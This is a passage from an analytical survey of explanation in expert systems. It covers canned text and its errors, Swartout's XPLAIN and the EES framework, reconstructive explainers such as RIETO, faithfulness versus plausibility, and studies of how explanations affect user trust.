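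The general citation was still true, because the relevant rule was presumably somewhere in the 95 pages, but it would have been equally true of almost any decision. The director argued that specific citations might have contained errors and caused confusion while the rules were being rewritten. The court found this argument not credible, partly because TennCare kept the general citation for more than three years after it had finished the rules. Writers of canned text also have to choose between specific explanations that may become wrong and general ones that stay true but explain little.

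However, the court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the law required notices to explain why a person failed to qualify for every category. TennCare has more than 40 categories, and its notices did not explain each one. For example, a notice to someone who had never been in foster care would not explain why the foster-care category did not apply.

The record also contains smaller errors of this kind. A mother who entered her son's working hours in TennCare's online portal saw the correct number with a fixed dollar sign in front of it, so 14 hours a week looked like 14 dollars. She also found mistakes in the portal's tutorial, which TennCare later fixed.

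This case applies well to expert systems because a program's rules selected stored sentences for readers who could not see the code and who might lose medical care if they believed what they read. But the evidence is a court record built around people whose cases had gone wrong, so it does not show what share of all notices was false. The ruling also decided only whether TennCare was liable and left the remedy for later.

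### Checks on stored text

The people who maintain such text have several ways to catch errors. Each works better for some changes than for others.

| Check | The code changes | The text changes | A change elsewhere affects the step | Knowledge of the field changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tied to a sentence | Yes, in the cases tested | Only if someone updates the test | Only if the test runs the whole program | No |
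| Joint review | Yes | Yes | Often missed | Yes, if a reviewer follows the field |
| Version stamp | Yes | Yes, if the text has its own version number | Only if the stamp covers the whole program | Only if the stamp expires |
| Automatic mismatch detection | Some errors | Some errors | Some, if the tool runs the program | No |

A test works best when it follows the same path as a real case. TennCare could have invented an enrollee for each category and withheld the assurance from its notices if TEDS failed to recognize even one. These enrollees would have needed old records for TennCare to convert, because the error in Hill's case arose during that conversion. If testers had typed them into the new system by hand, a case like his might have passed.

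In joint review, someone who knows the code and someone who knows the field read the text together whenever either of them changes something. It is the only check in the table that can evaluate a justification, but it also takes the most work, and people tend to skip it. Even when an error is found, it may not be fixed. TennCare's officials knew what was wrong with their legal citation and left it in place for years.

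A version stamp records which version of a step a sentence describes. If someone had checked the calcium sentence against version 12 of the step and the program now ran version 13, the program could withhold the sentence until someone checked it again. The doctor would then get no explanation instead of a possibly false one. Many of these checks would be unnecessary, however. In the projects that Wen and colleagues studied, at least 80 percent of code changes came without a change to the comments. Many of those comments were probably still correct, but with version stamps someone would have had to recheck them all.

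Programmers can also write the text so that less of it needs checking. Wen and colleagues describe a Groovy comment that listed the supported versions of Java. A developer replaced the list with a reference to the variable that holds it, so the comment no longer needs editing when the list changes. In another project, a developer moved three paragraphs from the top of a class to the lines they described, where the next person to edit those lines would see them. Kaelbling had proposed a stricter version of this in 1988, in which every comment would have to name the code it referred to. An explanation with such a link could at least appear on a programmer's screen whenever that code changed.

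A change in medical knowledge alone triggers none of these checks. The stamp therefore needs an expiry date, so that a cardiologist rereads the sentence every year or so even if nobody has changed the program.

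## Generating explanations from the knowledge that built the program

All of these checks compare two things that people wrote separately. Swartout instead had a computer produce the program and its explanations from the same recorded knowledge. His system, XPLAIN, contains an automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs. It wrote a new version of large parts of the Digitalis Advisor from stored medical facts and general methods of treatment, and recorded how it derived each step. When a doctor types "why?", XPLAIN composes its answer from this record.

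Researchers had studied automatic programming for its own sake, but Swartout believed that using it to produce explanations was new. XPLAIN writes the advisor once, before any doctor uses it. Like the old Advisor, the program does not change during a consultation.

### Medical facts and methods of treatment

XPLAIN stores facts and methods separately. The facts are in its domain model, which mostly records what causes what. Here is a simplified part of the model for digitalis, with arrows for causes:

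```
high calcium -----+
low potassium ----+--> increased automaticity --> ventricular fibrillation
more digitalis ---+
more digitalis ------> decreased conduction ----> slow heartbeat
```

Swartout compares the contents of the model to the facts medical students learn in class during their first two years. The model doesn't cover how a doctor should act on those facts, which students learn over the next two years while watching experienced doctors.

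The domain principles supply this practical knowledge. Each one is a general method with gaps in it, shown here in brackets. In simplified form, the principle for avoiding an overdose is:

```
goal:              anticipate the toxicity of [drug]
domain rationale:  [finding] causes [dangerous deviation], and
                   an increased level of [drug] also causes it
prototype method:  if [finding] exists, reduce the dose of [drug];
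                   otherwise keep the dose as it is
```

The goal is what the principle can achieve. The domain rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model, and the prototype method is a set of steps to fill in with whatever the pattern matches. A finding is something a doctor can observe in a patient, and a dangerous deviation is a harmful change such as ventricular fibrillation. The principle expresses the common-sense idea that a patient should get less of a drug if something about them makes its harmful effects worse. It contains no reference to digitalis or calcium.

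Each gap accepts only things of the right kind, so high calcium can fill the gap for a finding, but digitalis can't fill the gap for a dangerous deviation. If several principles fit a goal, XPLAIN uses the most specific one. For example, its general method for getting a value from the doctor is to ask what the value is, but its more specific method for yes-or-no values is to ask whether the condition is present.

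### From one principle to two checks

XPLAIN's writer, the part that does the programming, starts with the goal of administering digitalis. It divides this into subgoals, one of which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. The principle above has a matching goal, so the writer fills in digitalis as the drug and searches the domain model for the pattern.

In the simplified model, the pattern matches twice, once for high calcium and once for low potassium. Both increase automaticity, as does more digitalis, and increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The slow heartbeat produces no match because neither high calcium nor low potassium leads to it.

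The writer also applies three filters. The finding can't be the increased level of digitalis itself, which would otherwise fit the pattern. Each finding counts only once, even if it can cause several kinds of harm. The finding and the drug must also be "causally additive", meaning they do at least as much harm together as the sum of the harm each does separately.

The writer then fills in the prototype method once for each match:

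```
if high calcium exists, reduce the dose of digitalis;
otherwise keep the dose as it is

if low potassium exists, reduce the dose of digitalis;
otherwise keep the dose as it is
```

The full model also includes damage to the heart muscle, which produces a third check in the same way.

These steps are still too general for a computer to execute. The writer treats determining whether calcium is high and reducing a dose as new goals and searches for principles that achieve them. It continues until every step is a built-in operation, such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable. The result is the refinement structure, a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top, "anticipate toxicity" below it, the individual checks below that, and, at the bottom, the built-in operations that make up the program doctors run. XPLAIN keeps the rest of the tree, along with the facts that matched each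 pattern.

The writer treats the combination of high calcium and low potassium as another goal, with its own principle. Under this principle, the program runs the checks one after another and passes the dose from each to the next, so a patient with both conditions gets two reductions. The principle applies only if the effects of the conditions are additive and neither condition causes the other. If one caused the other, the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem.

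The same principle requires the writer to reduce the dose by multiplying rather than subtracting. Subtracting 0.10 milligrams for each of three conditions would turn a dose of 0.25 milligrams into −0.05. Multiplying by 0.8 for each condition gives 0.128 milligrams, and the dose stays positive however many conditions apply.

### How XPLAIN answers "why?"

Suppose the new program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?". XPLAIN's English generator finds the current step in the refinement structure and builds an answer from the parts of the record around it.

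| Part of the record | What it contributes to the answer |
|---|---|
| The goal above the current step | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity |
| The domain rationale, with its gaps filled | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and more digitalis also increases automaticity |
| The prototype method, with its gaps filled | If potassium is low, the system therefore reduces the dose |

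The old Advisor could supply only the first of these, a statement of its goals. Medical reasons like the one in the second row previously had to come from canned text.

In Swartout's sample session, the doctor next enters a potassium level of 3.7, and the program asks for calcium. The doctor types "why?" again. XPLAIN keeps track of what it has already explained, so it leaves out the links to ventricular fibrillation and digitalis. It states that high calcium *also* increases automaticity and that, "as with decreased serum potassium", the program reduces the dose if it finds high calcium. XPLAIN can draw this analogy without anyone having written it because the two checks came from the same principle. A doctor who asked about calcium first should get the full explanation instead.

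Typing "why?" repeatedly moves the explanation up the tree. For example, when the program asks about a disturbed heart rhythm that is a highly specific sign of digitalis poisoning, the first answer is that digitalis may cause this rhythm. The second is that the program is assessing digitalis toxicity and that looking for highly specific signs is one step in doing so. This answer contains no medical reason because the principle behind that step has no domain rationale. A doctor also can't find out *how* calcium increases automaticity by repeating the question, because each further "why?" leads to a broader goal instead of a deeper cause.

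XPLAIN handles bookkeeping better than the old Advisor did. A developer can label a step in a prototype method as of interest only to programmers, and every step that the writer derives from it inherits the label. The generator leaves these steps out when it addresses a doctor. With the filter off, the answer about the disturbed rhythm instead describes how the program sets a variable to 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, which would help someone maintaining the program. In the old Advisor, a programmer would have had to label each step of each check to get the same result.

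The generator can also translate a principle itself into English. When asked how it checked for sensitivity to digitalis in general, the old Advisor listed seven steps, such as "I check sensitivity due to calcium", without indicating what these conditions had in common. XPLAIN explains that it checks for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if one is present. It then lists the findings. Swartout attributes improvements like this to the recorded reasoning, not to the English generator, which he deliberately kept simple.

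### The error about myxedema

The old Advisor checked for six conditions that it treated as sensitivities: high calcium, low potassium, damage to the heart muscle, low oxygen in the blood, thyroid deficiency and advanced age. Each had its own procedure, and a programmer could add another without stating what made it a sensitivity. XPLAIN's principle defines a sensitivity as a condition that causes a danger digitalis also causes, where the combined danger is at least additive.

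Myxedema did not meet this requirement, because it acts by slowing the removal of the drug. Swartout came to a similar conclusion about advanced age, which tends to reduce kidney function.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor wants to keep 0.80 milligrams of digitalis in a patient's body, and the patient loses 30 percent of it each day. A daily dose of 0.24 milligrams replaces the loss. If myxedema reduces the loss to 20 percent, the target is still 0.80 milligrams, but the daily dose should fall to 0.16 milligrams. If a patient's heart is more sensitive to the drug, the doctor would lower the target itself. The difference matters because a program that confuses the two cases might reduce the dose in both but still use the wrong target.

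Swartout concluded that automatic programming makes builders think harder about their programs. This is plausible, but the evidence is one set of mistakes in one program, found by the person rebuilding it. Any careful rewrite might have exposed them. A cardiologist who had to write a canned sentence about why myxedema makes the heart more sensitive might have looked it up and found that it doesn't. But the cardiologist would have had no particular reason to ask whether myxedema adds to the effects of the other conditions, and XPLAIN's principles made Swartout ask this.

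XPLAIN also did not finish the correction, because Swartout had not yet rebuilt the part of the Advisor that models how the body excretes digitalis.

### What the shared source guarantees

If the writer derived a step from a principle, and nobody has since changed the step or the record, XPLAIN's explanation gives the principle and the facts that produced the step. A paraphrase can describe only the action, without the reason for it.

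If researchers discovered that calcium has no effect on automaticity, a developer would delete one causal link from the domain model and run the writer again. The pattern would no longer match calcium, so the new program would neither check calcium nor explain such a check. Additions work the same way. XPLAIN's version of the Advisor left out low oxygen, but Swartout expected that adding the right causal links would be easy.

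The facts themselves may be false. If a developer mistakenly drew an arrow from a harmless finding to automaticity, the writer could write a program that reduces the dose unnecessarily, and the explainer would give a fluent reason for it. Experts do make such mistakes. Both of Swartout's articles on XPLAIN place the sinoatrial node in the left atrium, although it is in the right. This mistake was in his prose and did not affect any doses, but a similar one in a domain model would appear in both the program and its explanation. A doctor reading the explanation might at least recognize the error.

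XPLAIN also could not justify its numbers. The arrows in the domain model had no weights, so the developer had to supply any that the writer needed. XPLAIN could report that it multiplied a dose by 0.8 because the patient's calcium was above 11, but the causal links did not explain either number. To assess poisoning, the program gave a weight of 4 to highly specific signs, 2 to moderately specific signs and 1 to nonspecific signs. It could print this formula, but the ranking of the signs did not imply those weights.

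XPLAIN couldn't explain the restrictions it placed on using its principles either. Swartout had concentrated on explanations for doctors and assumed that these restrictions would interest only programmers. As a result, a doctor who wondered why the new program no longer treated myxedema as a sensitivity could not have learned the reason from XPLAIN. Swartout later acknowledged that whether two conditions have additive effects is a medical question and that the system should be able to discuss it.

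An explanation can also give a sound reason for a step without showing how much the step matters. In one of Swartout's examples, the program recommends at 11 p.m. that a patient receive no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 milligrams. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference. XPLAIN had no way to mention this, though a cardiologist could have explained it in a one-sentence note.

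The guarantee covers only the code that the automatic writer produced. Swartout rebuilt the parts of the Advisor that anticipate and assess poisoning. He had not rebuilt the parts that judge whether the drug is helping and adjust the dose, though he foresaw no major conceptual obstacles. A developer can write such parts by hand, and XPLAIN can paraphrase their code but cannot give the medical reasons for it. Swartout saw his approach as extending the older methods, not replacing them. XPLAIN did not support canned text, but he thought it would be easy to add. A system that mixed these methods would need to show doctors on screen which sentences came from the recorded derivation and which a person had typed in.

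### The Explainable Expert Systems framework

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In 1985 he, Neches and Moore described a more general system, the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on a later stage of the project, Paris describes EES as a response to three faults in existing expert systems: their rules mixed several kinds of knowledge, their builders kept no record of the design, and their explanations relied on templates or canned text that could not support a conversation.

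EES separates the kinds of knowledge its explanations use. The domain model holds facts about the field and definitions of its terms. Plans hold general methods for solving problems. The refinement structure records how the writer turned those plans into specific steps, and an execution trace records what happened in a particular case. The definitions were an important addition because XPLAIN did not handle questions about what a term meant.

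Each plan has a description of what it can achieve, and the writer searches for a plan whose description matches its current goal. For example, a plan for diagnosing a faulty component can match the goal of diagnosing a faulty server, because the model classifies a server as a component. If no plan matches, the writer uses facts in the model to restate the goal. It can put the goal in equivalent terms, split it into parts that together cover the whole, or turn a goal about a set of things into a separate goal for each one. The writer records these changes too, so the explainer can show how a general method led to a specific action.

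The standard example is the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggests improvements to programs written in Lisp. The user chooses whether to make a program easier to read or easier to maintain. One of PEA's suggestions is to replace the command SETQ with SETF. Both commands store a value, but SETQ can store it only in a simple variable, such as X, while SETF can also store it in places that a function picks out, such as the first position in a list. Lisp programmers call any such place a generalized variable.

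In a conventional expert system, this advice would be a rule such as "replace SETQ with SETF", with no record of the reason. In EES, the domain model defines a change that improves maintainability as replacing a command with one that has a more general use. It also records what each command can do. The program writer combines these facts with a general plan for improving a characteristic of a program by applying changes that enhance it.

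XPLAIN always built its answers in much the same order. EES has a separate text planner, which starts with the effect that an explanation should have on the user and works down to individual sentences. Moore and Paris show the plan for the SETQ advice, which in outline is:

```
goal: the user decides to replace SETQ with SETF
  recommend the replacement
  persuade the user to make it
    appeal to the shared aim of easier maintenance
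      contrast the two commands
        inform: SETQ works only on simple variables
        inform: SETF works on any generalized variable
          explain the term "generalized variable"
            inform: it is a storage location
            inform: any access function can name it
```

The planner usually has several strategies for achieving each goal in the plan. It chooses among them using its model of the user, the conversation so far and the assumptions each strategy would require. In this case, the knowledge base contained many differences between the two commands, and the planner chose the one relevant to maintenance. The user model did not include the term "generalized variable", so the planner added a definition. A more experienced programmer should get the same advice without the last two lines of the plan. A separate program, Penman, turns the completed plan into English.

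Each sentence draws its content from the same knowledge that the program uses to give advice. Moore and Paris meant this to meet their requirement that explanations reflect the system's reasoning. But the planner still has to select facts, and here its goal is to persuade. If a programmer had a good reason to prefer SETQ, such as to show at a glance that only a simple variable is changing, a contrast chosen to support SETF could leave that reason out, making the explanation one-sided even though every sentence in it was true.

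The example also shows how an explanation can omit a debatable assumption. In a footnote, Paris accepts that some users may not agree that replacing SETQ with SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that this makes it more important for them to see the reason. The reason depends on the assumption that more general commands are easier to maintain. This assumption was the step most open to dispute, and it was in the text plan, but the explanation printed by Moore and Paris leaves it out. The explanation contrasts the two commands and defines the unfamiliar term without mentioning maintenance. Its readers had already chosen maintenance as their aim, so they could probably work out the connection.

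### Development cost and adoption

One objection to this approach is that it takes too much work. A builder who wants a program to explain that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous can type the sentence in a minute. For XPLAIN to generate that sentence, someone has to build a causal model, state the principles of treatment in a general form and supply an automatic programmer.

Swartout at first agreed. He planned to write the records of the program's development by hand because he feared automatic programming would be too hard. He changed his mind when he found that representing the knowledge was the main difficulty. Once he had represented it in enough detail to explain a program, having a computer write the program was not much harder. He suspected this was true in general and that no easier method would produce explanations based on an understanding of the program.

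His experience supports this only for a limited task. He chose not to deal with several standard problems of automatic programming, including how to choose between implementations, recover when a line of development fails, and make the finished program efficient. He also rebuilt only part of one advisor, whose medicine and methods he already knew well. Even if writing the program adds little to the work of representing the knowledge, representing it could take far more work than writing some canned sentences.

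Swartout also replies that separating facts from methods makes a program easier to change and reuse. He expected most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis to work for any drug once a developer had replaced the domain model. His extension of XPLAIN to assess signs of poisoning gives this some support, since he added facts to the model and wrote several new principles but did not have to change the writer. One new principle covered highly specific, moderately specific and nonspecific signs, because its goal left the degree of specificity open. Paris lists easier maintenance and better explanations as the two aims of EES.

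Whether an XPLAIN-style system saves time overall depends on how often people change the program. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing its knowledge takes 300 hours longer than writing ordinary code with canned text, but each later change takes two hours instead of five. The system would need 100 changes to make up the extra time. A system that grew like MYCIN, which gained almost 300 rules in three years, would pass 100 changes, but a small program changed only 20 times would still have taken 240 hours more. If each change saved only half an hour, making up the extra time would take 600 changes.

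Neither Swartout nor Moore and Paris report the hours of work that would settle this. Moore and Paris list four systems built with EES: PEA, two that diagnosed faults in a space station and in local computer networks, and one that helped doctors prescribe treatment in a cardiac intensive care unit. They reused "a considerable number" of the text planner's strategies across these fields, including those for defining terms and justifying actions. This suggests that many systems can share the work of building the explainer, but the objection is mainly about the work of writing facts and plans for each new field, and the reuse doesn't show that this work was small.

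Few developers appear to have adopted frameworks such as EES. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues wrote that developers had "not been too quick or too eager" to do so. They suggested that developers may find it onerous to write more abstract knowledge that the program does not need for its reasoning, and they thought it difficult for one person to be an expert both in a field and in how to communicate about it. They also mention a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but does not mention it again in the remaining 600 pages.

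Barzilay and colleagues were proposing a competing approach, so they had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of EES. Their remark about adoption is a general impression, and they gave no count to support it. But it is consistent with what Lacave and Díez concluded in 2004, more than 20 years after Swartout's article on XPLAIN, which was that most expert systems in use explained their reasoning less well than MYCIN had. If methods like Swartout's had become common, systems in use should have been giving better explanations than MYCIN by then.

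Low adoption is weak evidence that the explanations were poor or that the maintenance savings were imaginary. The developer pays for the domain model at the start, while the benefits go mostly to doctors and to whoever maintains the program years later. A company that sells a system once may have little reason to build the model, even if its customers would gain more than the model costs, whereas a hospital that maintains its own system for a decade has a stronger reason.

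The approach was least attractive to people who already had a working program, since they would have to rebuild it from principles. Swartout considered whether a computer could instead analyze existing code and infer the reasons behind it. He thought this would require nearly the same facts and principles as XPLAIN, and the answer could still be ambiguous because different reasons can lead to the same code. For example, such an analysis might wrongly classify the age limit in MYCIN's rule about alcoholics as medical evidence.

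## Explanations built separately from the reasoning

XPLAIN and EES brought explanations closer to the programs they described, but Michael Wick and William Thompson thought explanations were already too close to the programs. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they objected that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it.

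Reconstructive explanation uses two programs. A problem solver finds the answer, and an explainer with its own knowledge then builds an argument for it. The argument can include facts the problem solver never used and leave out steps it took. This separation between explanation and reasoning is a fault in canned text, so deliberately designing a system this way needs a good justification.

### The argument for reconstruction

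The defense starts from people's different needs. An engineer looking for a fault has to know what the program did, but a doctor mainly wants to know whether the advice is good. Kühn and Birk (1993), who built an explainer of this kind for factories, draw the same distinction in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* and accept that only a trace meets the engineer's need.

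The next premise is that the steps that suit a computer often make a poor argument, as with the old Digitalis Advisor's changes to its lists. If every step must also make sense to a doctor, the builder may have to give up a better method because it is hard to follow. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, sees reconstruction as a solution, because the problem solver can use whatever method works best and the explainer can substitute one the user will understand.

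For his third premise, Wick cites Ericsson and Simon's 1984 work to argue that experts cannot remember many of the details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. He suggests that the freedom to draw on other knowledge may be one reason human explanations are so good, in which case a program should have it too.

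The first two premises are sound, and Swartout accepted much of them. XPLAIN left out steps that interested only programmers and added medical reasons that the finished code did not contain. Wick agrees that its explanations were excellent but thinks they were still best suited to engineers. But these premises justify only leaving steps out, reordering them and adding facts about the field, not telling the doctor that the program took a step it never took.

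The comparison with human experts gives only limited support for building explanations separately from the reasoning. People reconstruct their reasoning because they have no complete record of it, whereas a program can keep one. Their reconstructions can also be wrong, and Clancey came to regard even carefully written justifications as rationales constructed afterward. Still, the comparison shows that an argument can be useful even if it doesn't record anyone's thinking. For example, a cardiologist's colleagues can judge her argument for a lower dose on its merits, regardless of how she reached that conclusion.

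### How closely the explainer follows the program

Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, keeps some connection between the expert system and the separate program that explains its conclusions. As Lacave and Díez describe it, the expert system supplies a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter controls which ones reach the explainer. The explainer searches its own knowledge of the field for concepts that justify those clues, and another module puts the result into English. The more clues the filter lets through, the more the explainer has to account for. If only the conclusion gets through, the explainer can use any argument that leads to it.

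Kühn and Birk's tool, RIETO, separates explanation from reasoning completely. It needs a problem, a solution and a knowledge base, but no trace of how the solution was reached. It can therefore justify a plan that a person wrote, which shows that its answers are not reports of what a program did.

Others wanted to keep more of the original reasoning. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, respond to an earlier paper by Wick and Thompson. They accept that an artificially constructed tree of reasons can be very useful and need not reflect the whole reasoning process, but they think it should give at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and how the program searched for an answer. The compromise is reasonable but hard to enforce, because nobody can test whether an explanation conveys the right feeling.

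### An explainer for lathe plans

A lathe shapes a piece of metal by spinning it against a cutting tool. A production plan lists the cuts and gives the tool, cutting speed and feed (the distance the tool advances per rotation) for each one. Choosing these well depends on physical theory and on practical experience, such as knowing which settings wore out the tools.

Kühn and Birk's group built RIETO's knowledge base by asking an expert to explain old plans from a filing cabinet, using passages from a textbook and his own experience. They stored each piece of knowledge as an ordinary sentence and translated many of them into formal rules that a computer could apply. A rule can link to the reason for it and to its source, which may be a book or a dated interview with a named expert.

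When a user asks why a property in the plan has a certain value, RIETO first collects the rules that draw a conclusion about that property, whatever the value. It discards those that don't apply to the problem and then those that conflict with the plan. Finally, it displays the sentence stored with the most specific remaining rule. In a sample session, a user asks why a cutting insert is size 15 and reads that a square insert of this size should be used for cuts with a medium chip section. The user can then ask why this recommendation is valid and where it came from, in this case a basic textbook on lathes.

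Two of Kühn and Birk's example recommendations show what the selection can hide. One is to keep the speed below 800 and the feed below 0.8 for a rough cut in cast iron, to prevent rapid tool wear. The other is to keep the speed below 600 for cast iron in general. The table applies RIETO's procedure to three invented plans for a rough cut in cast iron with a feed of 0.6.

| Speed in the plan | Limit of 800 for rough cuts | Limit of 600 for cast iron | Answer to "why this speed?" |
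|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Supports the plan | Supports the plan | A supporting recommendation |
| 700 | Supports the plan | Conflicts with the plan | Only the limit of 800 |
| 900 | Conflicts with the plan | Conflicts with the plan | A notice that RIETO cannot justify the speed, with both limits |

At 900, RIETO reports to the user that the answer looks wrong, which neither the toy program nor MYCIN's paraphrases could do. At 700, it finds one recommendation in favor and one against, but displays only the one in favor. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this step introduces a bias toward the given solution. An engineer might decide that the limit for rough cuts overrides the general one, but she has to see both limits to judge that.

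She can see them by asking "why not 500?" instead. RIETO then sorts the recommendations into those that favor only the plan, those that favor only her alternative and those compatible with both. The limit of 600 now appears as an argument for her alternative. She could also ask for all the system's knowledge about choosing the speed in this case. Both commands help, but only users who already have doubts are likely to try them.

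RIETO also uses stored text. It chooses an answer with formal rules, but the answer is a sentence that somebody wrote, and someone can change the sentence without changing the rule. Kühn and Birk's article contains an example of how the two can differ. The formal rule for rough cuts gives the number 800 without a unit. Their English examples give a cutting speed of 800 millimeters per second in one place and 800 meters per second, more than twice the speed of sound, in another. RIETO would compare a plan's speed with 800 in the same way whichever unit the sentence contained.

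### Whether reconstruction deceives the user

Kühn and Birk discuss this objection themselves, asking what good a convincing explanation is if there is no guarantee that the program used the knowledge in it, or will use that knowledge on similar problems. They concede the point for developers, but argue that a truthful assessment of the solution matters most for other users.

They compare three solutions to the same problem: the one that would work best in practice, the one the problem solver proposes, and the one the explainer can support with the best arguments. They think the explainer misleads the user if the solution it supports best is far from the one that works best. Suppose the best speed for a cut is 500 and the problem solver proposes 900. An explainer whose knowledge supports 500 will expose the mistake, even without information on how the problem solver reached 900.

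This is a strong reply for someone deciding whether to use one plan, because an independent second opinion can be worth more than an accurate account of how the first was formed. Wick similarly suggests that a system could place more confidence in a hypothesis when several problem-solving methods support it. He also compares reconstruction to the common experience of noticing something one had missed while explaining a problem to someone else. An explainer that tried to justify rules the system had learned from experience might find exceptions to them.

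These benefits depend on whether the explainer can reject the problem solver's answer. If it receives the answer and keeps searching until it finds some argument for it, finding one is no evidence that the answer is right. RIETO can reject an answer, but it shares its knowledge base with the problem solver. If someone typed 8,000 instead of 800 into a shared rule, both programs could accept a speed that would ruin the tool.

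Reconstruction also gives the user little help in predicting what the program will do next. Suppose an explainer for the XPLAIN version of the Digitalis Advisor drew on a textbook in which the danger from calcium begins at 10. For a patient with a level of 13, it would explain that the dose is lower because 13 is above 10. The advice and the medical reasoning could both be right. But the program's threshold is 11, so a doctor who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect a reduction for her next patient, whose level was 10.5.

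Careful wording can reduce this risk. "A level above 10 calls for less digitalis" is a claim about medicine, while "I reduced the dose because the level was above 10" is a claim about the program. Only the medical claim is justified in a reconstructed explanation. RIETO partly observes this limit. It does not accept "how?" questions, because it has no record from which to answer them.

### White lies

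An explanation may also differ from what the program does so that it is easier to understand. Swartout discusses such "white lies" using the Advisor's treatment of low potassium. An older version of the program made a fixed cut in the dose when potassium was low. A later version made the size of the cut depend on how low the potassium was. An explainer could describe the fixed cut first, because it is simpler, and then the variable one.

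Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what the simple version gets wrong. Suppose the old program multiplied the dose by 0.8 whenever potassium was below 3.5, and the new one reduces the dose by 4 percent for each 0.1 that potassium falls below 3.5. The patient's usual dose is 0.25.

| Potassium | Dose with the fixed cut | Dose with the sliding cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
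| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A student who reads about the fixed cut learns correctly that low potassium calls for less digitalis. But a doctor using the same explanation to check the dose for a patient with a potassium level of 2.5 would expect 0.20, and might suspect an error when the program recommends 0.15.

The first half of this explanation could be identical to an outdated sentence left over from the old version. It is honest only if the reader knows it is a simplification and gets the correction before acting on it. "As a first approximation, the program cuts the dose by a fifth" marks the statement as a simplification, and giving the sliding rule immediately afterward supplies the correction in time. If the correction appears only when the doctor asks another question, many doctors will never see it.

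An explainer can often avoid a false simplification by being less specific. "If potassium is low, the program reduces the dose" is as simple as the description of the fixed cut, and it is true of both versions. A false simplification is worth considering only when the less specific statement would teach too little, as it might for a student who needs a definite number to work through an example.

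### Faithfulness and plausibility

These examples show that an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility can differ. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced a particular output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The textbook account of the patient with a calcium level of 13 is plausible but not wholly faithful. The old Advisor's account of its changes to three lists is faithful, but a doctor might not find it convincing.

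Southwick warns that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the means to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on the conclusion or reject it. An explanation fails this test if it is just as persuasive when the program is wrong.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and an explainer produces convincing explanations for 95 percent of each group. If doctors check only the 50 recommendations whose explanations fail to convince them, they will find 5 of the 100 errors, the same number they would find on average by checking 50 recommendations at random.

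Another explainer is just as convincing about the right recommendations but is convincing about only 30 percent of the wrong ones. Doctors will be convinced 885 times, and about 97 percent of those recommendations will be right. If they check the other 115, they will find 70 of the 100 errors.

The better explainer in this calculation doesn't have to be faithful. A tool like RIETO could achieve such results if its knowledge was good and it reported conflicts openly. Faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee them either. The old Advisor faithfully reported that it counted myxedema as a sensitivity, and a doctor who shared that belief would have had no reason to object. But a faithful explanation lets a knowledgeable reader examine the actual step, as MYCIN's did with its faulty rule about steroids.

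### What persuades users

Researchers have measured whether explanations persuade people more often than whether they help people catch errors. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had 20 practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification of its conclusion, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

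Lacave and Díez cite this experiment as evidence that explanation affects whether people accept expert systems, and it also supports Swartout's view that users want justifications. But 20 auditors is a small group, and greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is good. The result is slightly worrying for anyone who uses canned text, because the type of explanation that persuaded the auditors most is also the hardest to check against the code.

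In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but convey no information. They started from a social psychology finding that people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one. In their laboratory study, 30 participants used a prototype that recommended food. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received placebic ones. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those for the real ones.

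With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations, so it does not show that they work equally well. Choosing food is also a low-stakes decision, and doctors might read explanations more critically. Still, the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how much users trust them. A hospital whose doctors said they liked the program's explanations would not know whether those explanations were true.

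### A classifier that chooses among written explanations

In *TED: Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions* (2019), Hind, Wei and colleagues proposed a modern method that also separates the explanation from the program's workings. It applies to classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign cases to categories. Normally each training example consists of the facts of a case and the correct decision. In TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), each example also includes an explanation, taken from a fixed set, that a person considers right for that case.

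The simplest version of TED joins the decision and the explanation into a single category. For digitalis, a builder might use these three:

```
category 1:  reduce the dose  +  "High calcium makes digitalis more dangerous."
category 2:  reduce the dose  +  "Low potassium makes digitalis more dangerous."
category 3:  keep the dose    +  "I found no reason to reduce the dose."
```

An ordinary classifier learns to assign patients to these categories. When it puts a new patient in category 1, the system separates the category into its decision and its explanation and displays both. Hind and colleagues tried the method on tic-tac-toe and loan decisions, and reported highly accurate explanations with no loss of accuracy in the decisions. They counted an explanation as accurate if it matched the one assigned to the case in the data, so the result does not show that the explanations were faithful.

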